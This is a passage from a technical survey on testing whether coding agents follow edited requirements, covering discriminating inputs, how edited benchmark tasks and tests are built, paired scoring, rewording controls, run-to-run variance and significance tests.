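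A new default is easy to miss. Behavioural changes in a library typically show up in other projects' tests as errors or failed checks, according to research that *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites, but a new default often causes no error, so only a test that checks the result will catch it. Some callers may also be unaffected. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites, which changed the default of a yes-or-no field from `False` to `None`. Python treats both values as false in an `if` statement, so code that only uses `if value` behaves as before, but code that checks `value == False` behaves differently.

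### Five outcomes

Once the tester knows D, there are two sets of tests to run on the agent's new program. The original tests expect f and the new tests expect g. They disagree on D and agree everywhere else, so the original tests outside D remain valid without any changes. Together, the results separate five outcomes:

| Results on D | Results outside D | Outcome | Example: missing postcodes must now raise an error |
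|---|---|---|---|
| All match g | All correct | Correct response | Raises the error for missing postcodes only |
| All match f | All correct | Stale solution | Still charges the standard rate |
| All match g | Some wrong | Response with damage elsewhere | Also rejects valid postcodes in lower case |
| Some match neither, or a mixture of f and g | All correct | Changed but wrong | Ships orders without a postcode free |
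| Not all match g | Some wrong | General failure | Charges nothing for any order |

A correct program must fail the original tests on D. If the shop's test suite already covers an order of exactly 50, a new program that passes the whole suite is stale.

An agent can meet a new requirement and still break other behavior. Wang and colleagues examined a SWE-bench issue in SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected points with real coordinates, wrongly reporting that the coordinates were imaginary. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. SymPy then accepted points with real coordinates, as the issue required, but it also accepted points with imaginary ones. The patch passed because the benchmark's tests didn't cover points with imaginary coordinates.

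Across the three agents, 29.6% of the patches that had passed behaved differently from the developer's on at least one generated test. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. Of those 22, 11 had broken something unrelated to the issue and six worked for only some of the inputs the issue covered. Four of the 77 were correct, and the researchers couldn't decide about the other 51. A correct program may differ from the reference solution where the task leaves a result open.

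Results outside D also depend on which inputs the tester tries, and the most useful are often those right next to D. Suppose an agent changes the shop's rule to `total >= 51`. This correctly charges for delivery on an order of 50 and gives the right results for orders of 40 and 60, but it wrongly charges for the 99 totals from 50.01 to 50.99. A hundred random tests would miss all of them about 37% of the time, while a single test at 50.01 would expose the mistake.

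### Weak and strong checks

Let p be the agent's program for the original task and q its program for the edited task. A weak check asks only whether their results differ on D. A strong check asks whether the new program gives the required result:

- **Weak:** q(x) ≠ p(x) for every x in D
- **Strong:** q(x) = g(x) for every x in D

The weak check needs both programs and some inputs from D, but no correct outputs to compare against. The strong check doesn't need the old program, but somebody must work out g(x) for each input or supply a reference solution. Neither check detects damage outside D, so separate tests are needed for that.

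For the shipping rule, the weak and strong checks are nearly equivalent. An order of 50 either ships free or doesn't, so if the old program was right and the new one gives the other answer, the new one is right too. A price, however, can differ from the old one and still be wrong. Suppose a customer has a voucher for 10 and an order of 100. The old rule deducts the voucher and then takes off 20%, which gives 72, while the new rule takes off 20% first, which gives 70. A new program that omits the voucher returns 80, which passes the weak check because it differs from 72, but fails the strong one.

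Sometimes a tester can predict the size of a change without knowing either result. In the voucher example, reversing the two steps always lowers the price by 2 if the order is at least 12.50, the minimum that keeps the price from falling below zero. The tester can therefore check that q(x) = p(x) − 2, the kind of rule Yi and colleagues put into their contracts. This check rejects the program that forgets the voucher, but it would miss an error that both programs share, such as adding the same wrong amount of tax to each price.

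Without a prediction, a tester can learn little from a difference in behaviour alone. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, introduced Testora, which runs the same tests on the code before and after a pull request, then asks a language model whether the description of the change explains any difference. One change to SciPy, a scientific library, was supposed to add support for new kinds of array. It also changed a statistical result from 2.3588 to 2.5285, and the developers merged it without noticing. Of Testora's warnings, 58% were right (its precision), and it caught 60% of the unintended changes (its recall). In July 2026, Hu and colleagues applied the same method of judging to 70 pull requests in which only their own tool had found a difference. The method flagged seven as regressions, and five of them were.

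A tester can also predict that an answer must reverse. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) uses this kind of metamorphic relation to find places where a program contradicts its documentation. In one example, a bug makes a function return "ine" instead of the package name "line". METAMON records this behaviour as a test asserting that the result equals "ine", and prompts a language model to judge whether the test agrees with the documentation. It then flips the assertion, so that the result must *not* equal "ine", and prompts the model again. The two verdicts should be opposite. METAMON puts each question to the model five times and adds up the scores, so a model that always answers that the test agrees gets a total of zero.

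On 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, METAMON reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48. Without the flipped questions, its warnings were little better than chance. It used GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. The relation is a weak check with any model, because a model that wrongly approves of "ine" and then rejects the flipped version has reversed its verdict as required but is wrong both times.

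The strong check misses an agent that always writes `total > 50` if it is applied only to the edited task. The weak check catches this agent, as does applying the strong check to the original task too. Applying the strong check to both tasks makes the weak check redundant, because if the first program matches f on D and the second matches g, their results must differ there.

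## How edited tasks and their tests are made

A test pair needs an edited description, a reference solution that satisfies it, and test inputs with the correct outputs. A tester can produce all three from one template, change the code and then describe the new code, or change the description and then write the code. Most mistakes happen when a person or a model translates between text and code.

### Filling in a template

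A template combines a description with gaps in it and a reference solution whose parameters match the gaps. For the shop, the code might look like this:

```python
def ships_free(total, limit, inclusive):
    if inclusive:
        return total >= limit   # "Orders of {limit} or more ship free"
    return total > limit        # "Orders over {limit} ship free"
```

The same function computes the correct answers before and after an edit, so a script can run it with both settings on every order total and list the discriminating inputs, D, where the answers differ. Switching `inclusive` off gives the familiar edit. Raising an inclusive limit from 50 to 80 puts every total from 50.00 to 79.99 in D.

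The benchmark *EngTrace* (2025) applies this principle to engineering problems. Each template is a Python program that draws values from reference data, redraws them until the situation is physically possible, and writes the question and the worked answer from a single calculation. A new value can also change the solution method. For example, faster flow in a pipe can become turbulent, which requires a different formula. Because each template has fixed wording, *EngTrace* also tests the effect of rephrasing 275 questions. Scores changed by no more than 0.05 for nine of the eleven models.

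*PPM* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies templates to existing programming problems. The tool adds a one-sentence instruction to the description for what to do with the result, and appends matching code to the reference solution. The test inputs stay the same, and running the combined code on them gives the new outputs. For example, suppose the problem is to count the vowels in a word and the added instruction is to double the count. D then contains every word with at least one vowel, since doubling zero gives zero.

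A template only covers the edits its author thought of, and a mistake in its reference solution affects every task made from it.

### Changing the code first

A tester can also start with a working solution to an existing problem, make a small change to the code (for example, `>=` to `>`), run it to get the expected outputs, and write the description last. Zhang and colleagues made their edited tasks by changing the code first. *CreativeBench* (2026) also starts from code, but it merges whole programs instead of making small edits. GPT-4.1 combined pieces of code from different domains into one solution, wrote inputs for it, ran it on those inputs, and then described the problem it solved.

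Working in this order guarantees that a solution exists and that the expected outputs match it, but the description may still be wrong. If a model describes `total > 50` as "orders from 50 upwards ship free", tests that only run the code will all pass, but an agent that follows the description will write `total >= 50` and fail. Somebody has to compare the description with the code, and Zhang and colleagues had four programmers review every pair.

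The expected outputs should come from running the new code, not from a model's prediction of what it does. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote seven tests that together ran every line of a program that sorts strings into groups. The researchers then changed the program so that it ignored the last string. The correct result for one test became 9, but the model's new test still checked for the old result.

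### Changing the text first

Editing the task text first gives the tester the most control over what the agent reads, but someone must then write a correct solution to the new problem. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had GPT-4 do most of this work. They started from HumanEval, a set of 164 short, handwritten Python problems. One part of their benchmark, Subtle, makes a small change to each of 100 problems. For example, a function that counted all vowels must now count only lower-case ones.

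GPT-4 wrote the new description, a solution and some test inputs, corrected the examples in the description, and then solved the problem again. If the two solutions gave different outputs, GPT-4 reworded the description and repeated the process. GPT-4 could misread the description the same way both times, so the researchers also checked every problem by hand. The 51 models they tested scored 24% lower on average on the edited problems than on the 100 originals.

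Luo and colleagues instead had experts write the new solutions. Their benchmark, CTF-Code (May 2025), starts from the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection taken from programming-contest sites. OpenAI's o1-mini already solved 95.6% of these, so difficulty alone was less likely to explain a failure on an edited version. The researchers then worked through six steps:

1. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and o1-mini each wrote five candidate edits per problem. The prompt asked for a slight change to the problem that would greatly change the solution, with the sample inputs and outputs updated to match.
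2. The researchers discarded every candidate whose text differed from the original by more than 0.13 on their scaled edit distance.
3. Four programmers, each with at least a bronze medal from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, judged whether the remaining candidates were solvable, whether they needed a different solution, and whether their difficulty had changed. Two programmers judged each candidate independently, and a third settled disagreements by majority vote.
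4. The programmers wrote a solution for each candidate that passed.
5. A formula selected one candidate for each original problem.
6. The researchers ran the new solution on the original test inputs to get the new expected outputs.

This produced 186 pairs. The formula in step 5 selects the candidate with the highest score:

score = code difference − 1.2 × text difference

The text difference is the edit distance from step 2, and the code difference is one minus the cosine similarity of the two solutions' numerical representations. For example, a candidate with a code difference of 0.30 and a text difference of 0.12 scores 0.156. Another with a code difference of 0.20 and a text difference of 0.02 scores 0.176, so it ranks higher even though its code changes less.

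Neither part of the formula measures how many inputs' answers change. The annotators' instructions favoured edits that changed more answers, but two very different programs can give the same answer for almost every input. In the card puzzle, for instance, adding "adjacent" changes the answer for only one in six starting rows.

Reusing the old inputs in step 6 ensures that a lower score on the edited task isn't due to harder test inputs. It also lets a researcher run an agent's two programs on the same input and see where they differ.

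### How models scored on CTF-Code

Luo and colleagues tested models from 2023 to early 2025. Most scored much lower on the edited tasks than on the originals, often by more than 15%. Scores fell less for reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models had a smaller gap between original and edited tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the edited tasks.

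The exact scores that Luo and colleagues list are for smaller open models, including two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B that they trained on different sets of instructions:

| Model | Original tasks | Edited tasks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, trained on Evol-Instruct | 76.3% | 59.9% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, trained on OSS-Instruct | 75.5% | 58.6% | 22% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 48.8% | 43.4% | 11% |
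| InverseCoder 6.7B | 47.8% | 39.1% | 18% |
| WaveCoder 6.7B | 47.7% | 39.2% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B Instruct | 45.8% | 38.1% | 17% |

No model should be able to solve a broken task, so if many of the edited tasks had been faulty, Claude would probably have lost points too. Instead it gained two or three points, but this doesn't show that the edited tasks were easier, because the gain amounts to only about five of the 186 tasks.

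According to Luo and colleagues, the most common error was to solve the edited problem as if it were the original, though they don't report how often this happened. Other programs responded to the edit but implemented it incorrectly, for example by confusing lists with sets or mishandling a boundary. The scores alone can't separate these errors from the effect of new wording. The candidates labelled "Robust" would have made good controls for rewording, but the published comparison covers only original and edited tasks.

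Newer models also score lower when a problem changes, though the newer benchmarks make larger changes. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) altered contest problems so that they needed a different or faster algorithm. On 52 problems, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92.3% to 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 86.5% to 56.5%. Only 19.2% of GPT-5.4's failed programs and 12.8% of Claude's reused the old algorithm. AlgoBench also rejects a new problem if its text is too similar to the original, which is the opposite of CTF-Code's rule.

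*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) pairs problems that differ in one structural detail. In one pair, the task is to colour the points of a network so that linked points never match. The version with two colours is easy, while the version with three is NP-complete and has no known fast solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 12 models, solved 94.4% of the easy versions and 68.4% of the hard ones. This gap may come from the new problem being harder, whereas CTF-Code tried to hold difficulty constant.

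### What inherited inputs can miss

The original test inputs were good at catching mistakes in the original task but may not include anything in D. One of CTF-Code's original problems is to count the passengers over 60 in a list of records, each containing a phone number and a two-digit age. Suppose a test lists three passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, all with different phone numbers, so the correct count is 2.

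The annotators' worksheet includes two edits to this problem. In one, the ages are written in hexadecimal (base 16), so "40" means 64. The correct count becomes 3, so the old test catches a stale solution. D contains every list with at least one age written as 40 to 60.

The other edit counts only passengers over 60 whose phone numbers are unique. The answer for this list is still 2, so a solution to the original task passes. To expose that solution, a test needs two passengers with the same number, at least one of them over 60. The worksheet marks this edit as needing new test cases, although under the published method edited tasks keep exactly the original inputs.

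Tests that reuse old inputs can also fail an outdated solution but pass a wrong new one. Suppose the shop tested its 30-day returns period with parcels returned on days 5, 30 and 31. When the period falls to 14 days, the expected results become accept, reject and reject. The old program fails on day 30, but a program that accepts returns up to day 20 passes all three tests. Only inputs near the new limit, such as days 14 and 15, would reveal this mistake.

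Even a large set of test inputs may include none in D. The Subtle problems from Xia and colleagues reuse inputs from an expanded version of HumanEval, about 745 per problem on average, but even that many could miss an edit as narrow as the shop's change from "50 or more" to "over 50".

A tester who adds inputs should add them to both the original and edited tasks where both permit them, and compute the expected outputs separately from each task's reference solution. For the returns period, the tests for both versions would then include days 14 and 15. Adding these inputs only to the edited task would make its tests stricter, which alone could lower its score.

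The simplest way to find out whether the new tests include anything in D is to run the old reference solution on them. Song and colleagues do this for every candidate problem and reject those where the old solution passes, which removed 347 of their 1,212 candidates. Three further checks left 598. When they skipped the check on the old solution, that solution passed on 38.7% of the resulting problems, compared with 3.2% for the full process.

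Their check also fails programs that run out of time. If an edit raises the maximum length of a list from 2,000 to 200,000, a slow program may fail even if all its answers are right. This tests whether the agent noticed that the program must be faster, but D, which compares outputs, may contain no inputs from the original range.

Tests that reject the old solution may still accept other wrong programs. One AlgoBench problem is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The submitted programs gave priority to the items with the most value per unit of weight, and all of them passed, so the tests evidently contained no case in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. It does so with a limit of 10 and items weighing 6, 5 and 5, worth 9, 7 and 7. The shortcut packs only the first item, for a value of 9, while the other two fit together and are worth 14.

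### When the tests still expect the old answers

CTF-Code recomputes its expected outputs after every edit. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, June 2025) omits this step. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote 100 LiveCodeBench problems in seven ways. The researchers describe the rewrites as preserving the original logic, and some do, such as retelling a problem as a story. But two of the seven are requirement edits because they reverse the objective, for example by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest.

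The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how well each rewrite preserved the original task, on a scale up to 10. Stories averaged 8.89, milder reversals 2.56, and stronger reversals 1.83.

Reported accuracy collapsed under the stronger reversals, from 95.0% to 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 90.0% to 15.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures would be striking if the tests had expected the new answers, but many did not. The prompt told Llama to update the examples in each description, but the method includes no step for recomputing the expected outputs with a new reference solution. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that outdated tests were a pervasive problem, and their worked cases show the effect:

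| Edit | Input | Old answer | Correct new answer | Answer the tests expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count passengers aged 60 or under, instead of over 60 | Ages 75, 92, 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Add the squares of numbers whose position does *not* divide the list's length, instead of those whose position does | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| Count pairs whose chosen digits share a factor above 1, instead of those that share none | 30, 72, 9, 96, 82 | 7 | 3 | 3 for one model, 0 for three others |

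On the passenger problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-14B all wrote `age <= 60` and returned the correct answer of 1, but failed because the test expected 2. Qwen2.5-Coder passed because it ignored the edit and wrote `age > 60`, which returned 2. In the last row, the expected answer of 0 is wrong under both versions of the task, so no correct program could have passed.

Every correct new program fails the tests on D that still have the old answers, and every stale solution passes them. A low score could therefore mean that a model had followed most of the edits. Some tests had the new answers, some had the old ones and at least one had neither, so the scores don't show how well the models responded.

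The overall scores also contradict the breakdown by difficulty. Under the stronger reversals, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.3% on easy problems, 18.0% on medium and 23.5% on hard, so its overall score can't be the reported 42.6%. Weighting the three scores by the number of problems in each group gives about 22%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives about 4%, not the reported 15.0%.

Some of the individual programs still show real failures to follow an edit, because a reader can compare the code with the edited requirement. Gemini 2.5 Flash maximised a value that the original problem maximised but the edited one asked it to minimise. On another problem, it made some of the required changes but still removed the largest number from each row instead of the smallest. But Roh and colleagues' broader conclusion that models cannot reverse an objective goes too far, since three models did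 so on the passenger problem.

### A checklist for accepting a pair

Before using a pair to test an agent, a tester can check four things:

1. **The new reference solution passes every test for the edited task.** This proves little if the same solution produced the expected outputs, so a second program should confirm them. It can be slow, as long as it is simple enough to trust on small inputs. Song and colleagues compare the two programs on at least 1,000 random inputs, and without this check 16.8% of their problems had a faulty reference solution. *AutoCode* (2025) also cross-checks reference solutions against slow, exhaustive ones. The new solution must reproduce the examples in the description too, a check that Sayeedi and colleagues automate.

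2. **The old reference solution fails on D.** The tests must include at least one input from D, and the old solution should fail on exactly the inputs where the tester predicted a change. A failure anywhere else means that the prediction, the new solution or an expected output is wrong.

3. **Both reference solutions pass outside D.** These tests should include inputs right next to D.

4. **Two readers derive the same requirement from the edited description.** Each reader should work out the answers to a few inputs, including some in D, without seeing the code, the other reader's answers or the original description. Someone who has seen the original may guess what the editor meant and overlook a mistake in the text.

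Human readers find faults that automatic checks miss. After all the automatic checks, Sayeedi and colleagues had three people compare each of 480 rewritten descriptions with its source. The readers found 20 that changed the task or introduced an error, and the researchers removed them. At the same rate, about 70 of the roughly 1,600 unread descriptions would be faulty.

In the shop example, order totals of 49.99, 50.00 and 50.01 are enough for the checks that run code. But if a customer uses a voucher for 10 on an order of 55, one reader might compare 55 with the limit and another might compare 45. So the tester must either add a sentence about vouchers to both descriptions or leave vouchers out of the tests.

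## How responsiveness is scored

To measure responsiveness, the tester has to compare an agent's results on the two tasks in each pair. The simplest score, the share of edited tasks solved, doesn't show why the agent passed or failed. An agent that solves 70% of the edited tasks may have failed the rest because it ignored the edits, couldn't solve those problems in any form, or made unrelated mistakes. It may also have passed some by luck, like the agent that always writes `total > 50`.

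### The paired table

Suppose an agent attempts 200 pairs, with a fresh session for every task so that it never sees both versions together.

| | Solves edited task | Fails edited task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solves original task** | 125 | 35 | 160 |
| **Fails original task** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The agent scores 80% on the original tasks and 70% on the edited ones. It solved only the original task in 35 pairs and only the edited task in 15. The 10-point drop understates the problem because those 15 pairs cancel out 15 of the 35.

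The 25 pairs it failed in both forms reveal little about the edits, since the agent may simply be unable to solve those problems. The informative pairs are the 160 competent pairs, whose original task it solved. It failed the edited task in 35 of them, a loss of 35/160, or 21.9%. (SpecPath, a benchmark of agents in repositories with changing requirements, also uses a conditional measure.)

An agent can score 80% on the original tasks and 70% on the edited ones with very different losses. If this agent had solved edited tasks only where it also solved the original, it would have lost 20 competent pairs, or 12.5%. If it had solved the edited task in all 40 pairs where it failed the original, it would have lost 60, or 37.5%.

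The loss includes every kind of failure, so the tester also has to check how each of the 35 programs failed. Suppose 21 of them are stale solutions and the other 14 failed in other ways. The *stale rate* is then 21/160, or 13.1%.

### CheckList and contrast sets

Both parts of this measure, the predicted change and the paired score, come from 2020 research on language processing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from metamorphic testing. Its invariance tests check that the answer stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline. Its *directional expectation tests* make changes that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet shouldn't make a model rate it as more positive. Google's commercial service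 failed 34.6% of tests of this kind, and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

A model that rated every tweet the same would pass, since its rating would never rise. Other directional tests specify the new answer. When the testers changed a person's name in one of two similar questions, the model should have answered that the questions were not duplicates. BERT, a widely used language model at the time, got this wrong in 35.1% of cases. CheckList's directional tests don't require the tester to know whether the model's first answer was right. This makes them easy to run on unlabelled data, but it also means they can't identify competent pairs.

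Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) required correct answers both before and after a change in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts took items from ten existing test sets and made small changes that usually altered the right answer. An item and its altered versions form a *contrast set*, and a model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every item right. For the 200 coding pairs, consistency is 125/200, or 62.5%.

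On one test, a model had to judge whether a sentence was true of two images. It scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the altered ones, but its consistency was only 30.1%. Consistency was lower partly because each set contained about two altered items and the model had to get them all right.

Another test came closer to measuring stale answers. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes the demanding. A program that analyses sentence structure had a consistency of 17.3% on such pairs. Because there were only two reasonable answers, Gardner and colleagues concluded that the program almost never changed its answer when the phrase changed.

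On four of the test sets, people who hadn't written the changes scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the altered items than on the originals, so the altered items were not simply harder. As with metamorphic relations, a pass proves much less than a failure. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Consistency is less useful than the loss among competent pairs for comparing agents of different ability. An agent that solves 60 of the 200 original tasks and the edited versions of those 60 has a consistency of 30%, even though it followed every edit that could be checked.

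*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) calculates how far accuracy limits consistency. If a model solves *a* tasks across *n* pairs, it solves at least *a* − *n* pairs in both forms (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2. The agent in the example solved 300 tasks across 200 pairs, so it solved between 100 and 150 pairs in both forms.

Johnson and Marasović then compared two models from the contrast-set research that had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%. The first, the sentence-structure program, had an accuracy of 55.3%, and almost any random arrangement of its correct answers would have been more consistent. The second had an accuracy of 40.1% and was at least as consistent as 97.8% of random arrangements. This comparison assumes that all items are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the coding example,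 the agent solved 125 pairs in both forms, while random arrangement would give about 112. The agent may have exceeded 112 only because some pairs were hard in both forms.

### Subtracting the effect of wording

Some of the loss may come from the new wording alone, so the tester also gives the agent a rewording control for each of the 160 competent pairs and runs the original tests. Suppose the agent fails 16 of these controls, or 10.0%. Then the change of meaning could account for only 21.9 − 10.0 = 11.9 points of the loss.

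A model may do well on a task partly because it memorized the text. *When Prompts Go Wrong* notes that altering a description can break the match with the memorized text, so that scores fall even if the model reasons as well as before. Rewording the task without changing the requirement also breaks the match, but the remembered solution is still correct. The reworded task therefore serves as a control that measures how much unfamiliar text lowers the score, without penalising the agent for returning the old program. Zhang and colleagues measured such a control for their Harmful Memorization Index.

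The rewording used as a control should change about as much text as the edit does, and in a similar way. *Code Roulette* (2025) altered prompts for four models and measured how similar the resulting code was to the code from the original prompts. Heavy typing errors reduced similarity to about 0.3, while synonyms and paraphrases had much weaker effects. A control full of typing errors would therefore exaggerate the effect of wording and hide failures to follow the edit.

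*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* used most of this design for a related task, writing tests for a program. For each of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers kept 100 programs for which all of the model's tests passed. They then altered the programs and had the models write new tests. When the alteration changed what the program did, 66.5% of the new tests passed, a drop of 33.5 points from the original 100%. When it changed only the code's appearance, 79% passed, a drop of 21 points. The drop was therefore 12.5 points larger when the program's behavior changed.

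More than 99% of the failing tests in the first group passed on the original program, so nearly all of them still matched its old behaviour. That looks like much stronger evidence of stale answers than the 12.5-point difference. The subtraction behind that difference may remove too much, because the alterations that preserved behaviour changed more of the code, typically one or two lines instead of one.

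The subtraction is only an estimate in the coding example too. The 11.9 points correspond to 19 pairs, but the agent wrote 21 stale solutions. The two numbers can differ because the stale rate is based on what the programs did, while the subtraction relies on the assumption that new wording causes as many failures on the edited tasks as on the reworded ones.

### Agents that vary from run to run

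An agent can also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same wording. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, at two settings for how randomly the model picks its next word. Depending on the combination and setting, the scores of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

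Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change which word the model picks. In one task, two such runs of Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, and put its patch in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

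This variation inflates the loss among competent pairs. Suppose an agent always solves 120 of the 200 original tasks and solves each of the other 80 half the time. On average, its first run solves 120 + 40 = 160. If it repeats those 160, it will fail about half of the 40 it had solved by luck. That is a loss of 20/160, or 12.5%, even though the tasks have not changed.

The remedy is to run the unchanged tasks again and use the result as a baseline. If the agent in the main example fails 9 of its 160 competent tasks on a second attempt, the 35 losses break down as follows:

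- **Random variation:** 9 pairs, or 5.6 points
- **New wording:** 16 − 9 = 7 pairs, or 4.4 points
- **Change of meaning:** 35 − 16 = 19 pairs, or 11.9 points

The rewording control already includes random variation, so the tester must not subtract the baseline a second time.

A tester can also require more than one success before calling a pair competent. If the agent must solve the original task five times out of five, a task that it solves half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of qualifying. But fewer pairs then remain. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run in one harness, but only 15.5% in all five attempts.

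Those were open models, well behind the best systems of 2026, and some newer models vary less. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications with changing requirements, repeated its evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

Variation between runs of a single task can still be large compared with the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Results from identical runs typically varied more than the six averages did, and comparisons using three runs per combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much results vary on one's own tasks before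 treating a small difference as real.

More runs can't make up for having too few pairs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance in a score into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from repeated answers

Averaging over several runs reduces only the variance from repeated answers. In Wang's measurements, this was usually the larger part of the variance when two models answered the same questions, so repeated runs were often worthwhile. But 100 runs on ten pairs would still be weak evidence about edits in general.

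### A significance test for pairs

The usual test for paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose two results differ. In the main example, the agent did better on the original task in 35 of these pairs and on the edited task in the other 15. If the two versions were equally hard for the agent, each version would be equally likely to have the better result in each of these pairs, as in a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 occurs in about 0.7% of sets of 50 tosses, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

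This shows that the edited tasks were harder for the agent, but not that it ignored the edits. The test can also miss an agent that ignored many of them. With a 35 to 35 split, it would have found no difference, even if all 35 failed programs were stale.

Comparing the edited tasks with the reworded controls is more useful. Among the same 160 pairs, the agent failed 35 edited tasks and 16 reworded ones. If it never failed both tasks in a pair, the split is 35 to 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Any pairs where it failed both drop out of the test, which makes the split more uneven. If there were six such pairs, the split would be 29 to 10, with a probability of about 0.3%.

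Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for how many pairs such a test needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in scores that the tester wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the difference within a pair. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the example, δ is 0.10. The results differ in a quarter of the pairs, so σ² = 0.25 − 0.10² = 0.24 and N is about 190. The tester's 200 pairs are just enough to detect a 10-point drop, but detecting a 5-point drop would take about four times as many. Ignoring the pairing would also increase N. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many items as the unpaired one.

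For a single task, the tester needs many runs instead of many pairs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate on one scenario takes about 100 runs, and proposes a verdict of "inconclusive" when there are too few runs.

### Edits that should change nothing

All these measures can mislead if every edit in the test requires a change. Suppose an agent writes `total >= 50` for the shop's original rule and switches to `total > 50` whenever the text looks different. It gets full marks for "Orders over 50 ship free", but it makes the same switch for "Orders of at least 50 ship free", a rewording for which the old program was still right. An agent that ignores all edits passes every rewording and fails every requirement edit. Averaging the scores from the two kinds of test would give both agents 50%, so the tester should report them separately.

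*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measures both kinds of error in a different task, where models predict how software will behave after a change instead of writing patches. They read the code of a small service, such as a shopping cart or a ledger, along with a record of earlier calls to it and one change to its code or stored data. They then predict the changed service's responses to 40 further calls. The correct responses come from running the changed service.

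In one scenario, changing a 0 to a 1 in a program that limits how often users can make requests makes it reject any request for an amount of 1. Only six of the 40 responses change, so a model that ignores the edit can still get 34 right. Across all 255 scenarios, a model that ignored every edit would get 75.7% of responses right but none of the altered ones. Zhang therefore bases the main score on the altered responses, which are the equivalent of the discriminating inputs. Four models scored between 54.3% and 61.7% when given the correct answers to earlier calls. When DeepSeek V4-Flash got an altered response wrong, it gave the response from before the edit 34.3% of the time.

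To test for the opposite error, Zhang created 106 scenarios in which the change affected none of the responses. A model could get every answer right by assuming that the responses stayed the same, but the three models tested scored only 82.3% to 84.5%. Zhang later replaced these scenarios with 255 that used the same services, earlier calls and future calls as the main ones but made a harmless change. DeepSeek V4-Flash wrongly predicted a changed response in 21.2% of its readable answers, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 24.7%.

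Some of these errors may not be reactions to the edit. Zhang counts any readable wrong answer as an invented change, but a model may have just miscalculated a balance. In the main scenarios, the same models got 20.4% and 24.7% of the *unaffected* responses wrong, about the same rate. Running the scenarios without an edit would give a baseline for separating the two causes.

Agents that write patches also make unnecessary changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench Verified issues after already applying the developer's fix. The agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. This range counts any change to executable code, even one that doesn't affect the program's behaviour, so it doesn't directly measure how often agents broke the program.

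When GPT-5.4 mini was told to reproduce the problem first, and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, it correctly made no change on 88.5% of issues, up from 60.5%. But on 150 issues that still needed work after a faulty earlier patch, the same instruction increased how often it wrongly left the code alone, from 77.3% to 93.6%.

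## Models that return the familiar solution to an altered problem

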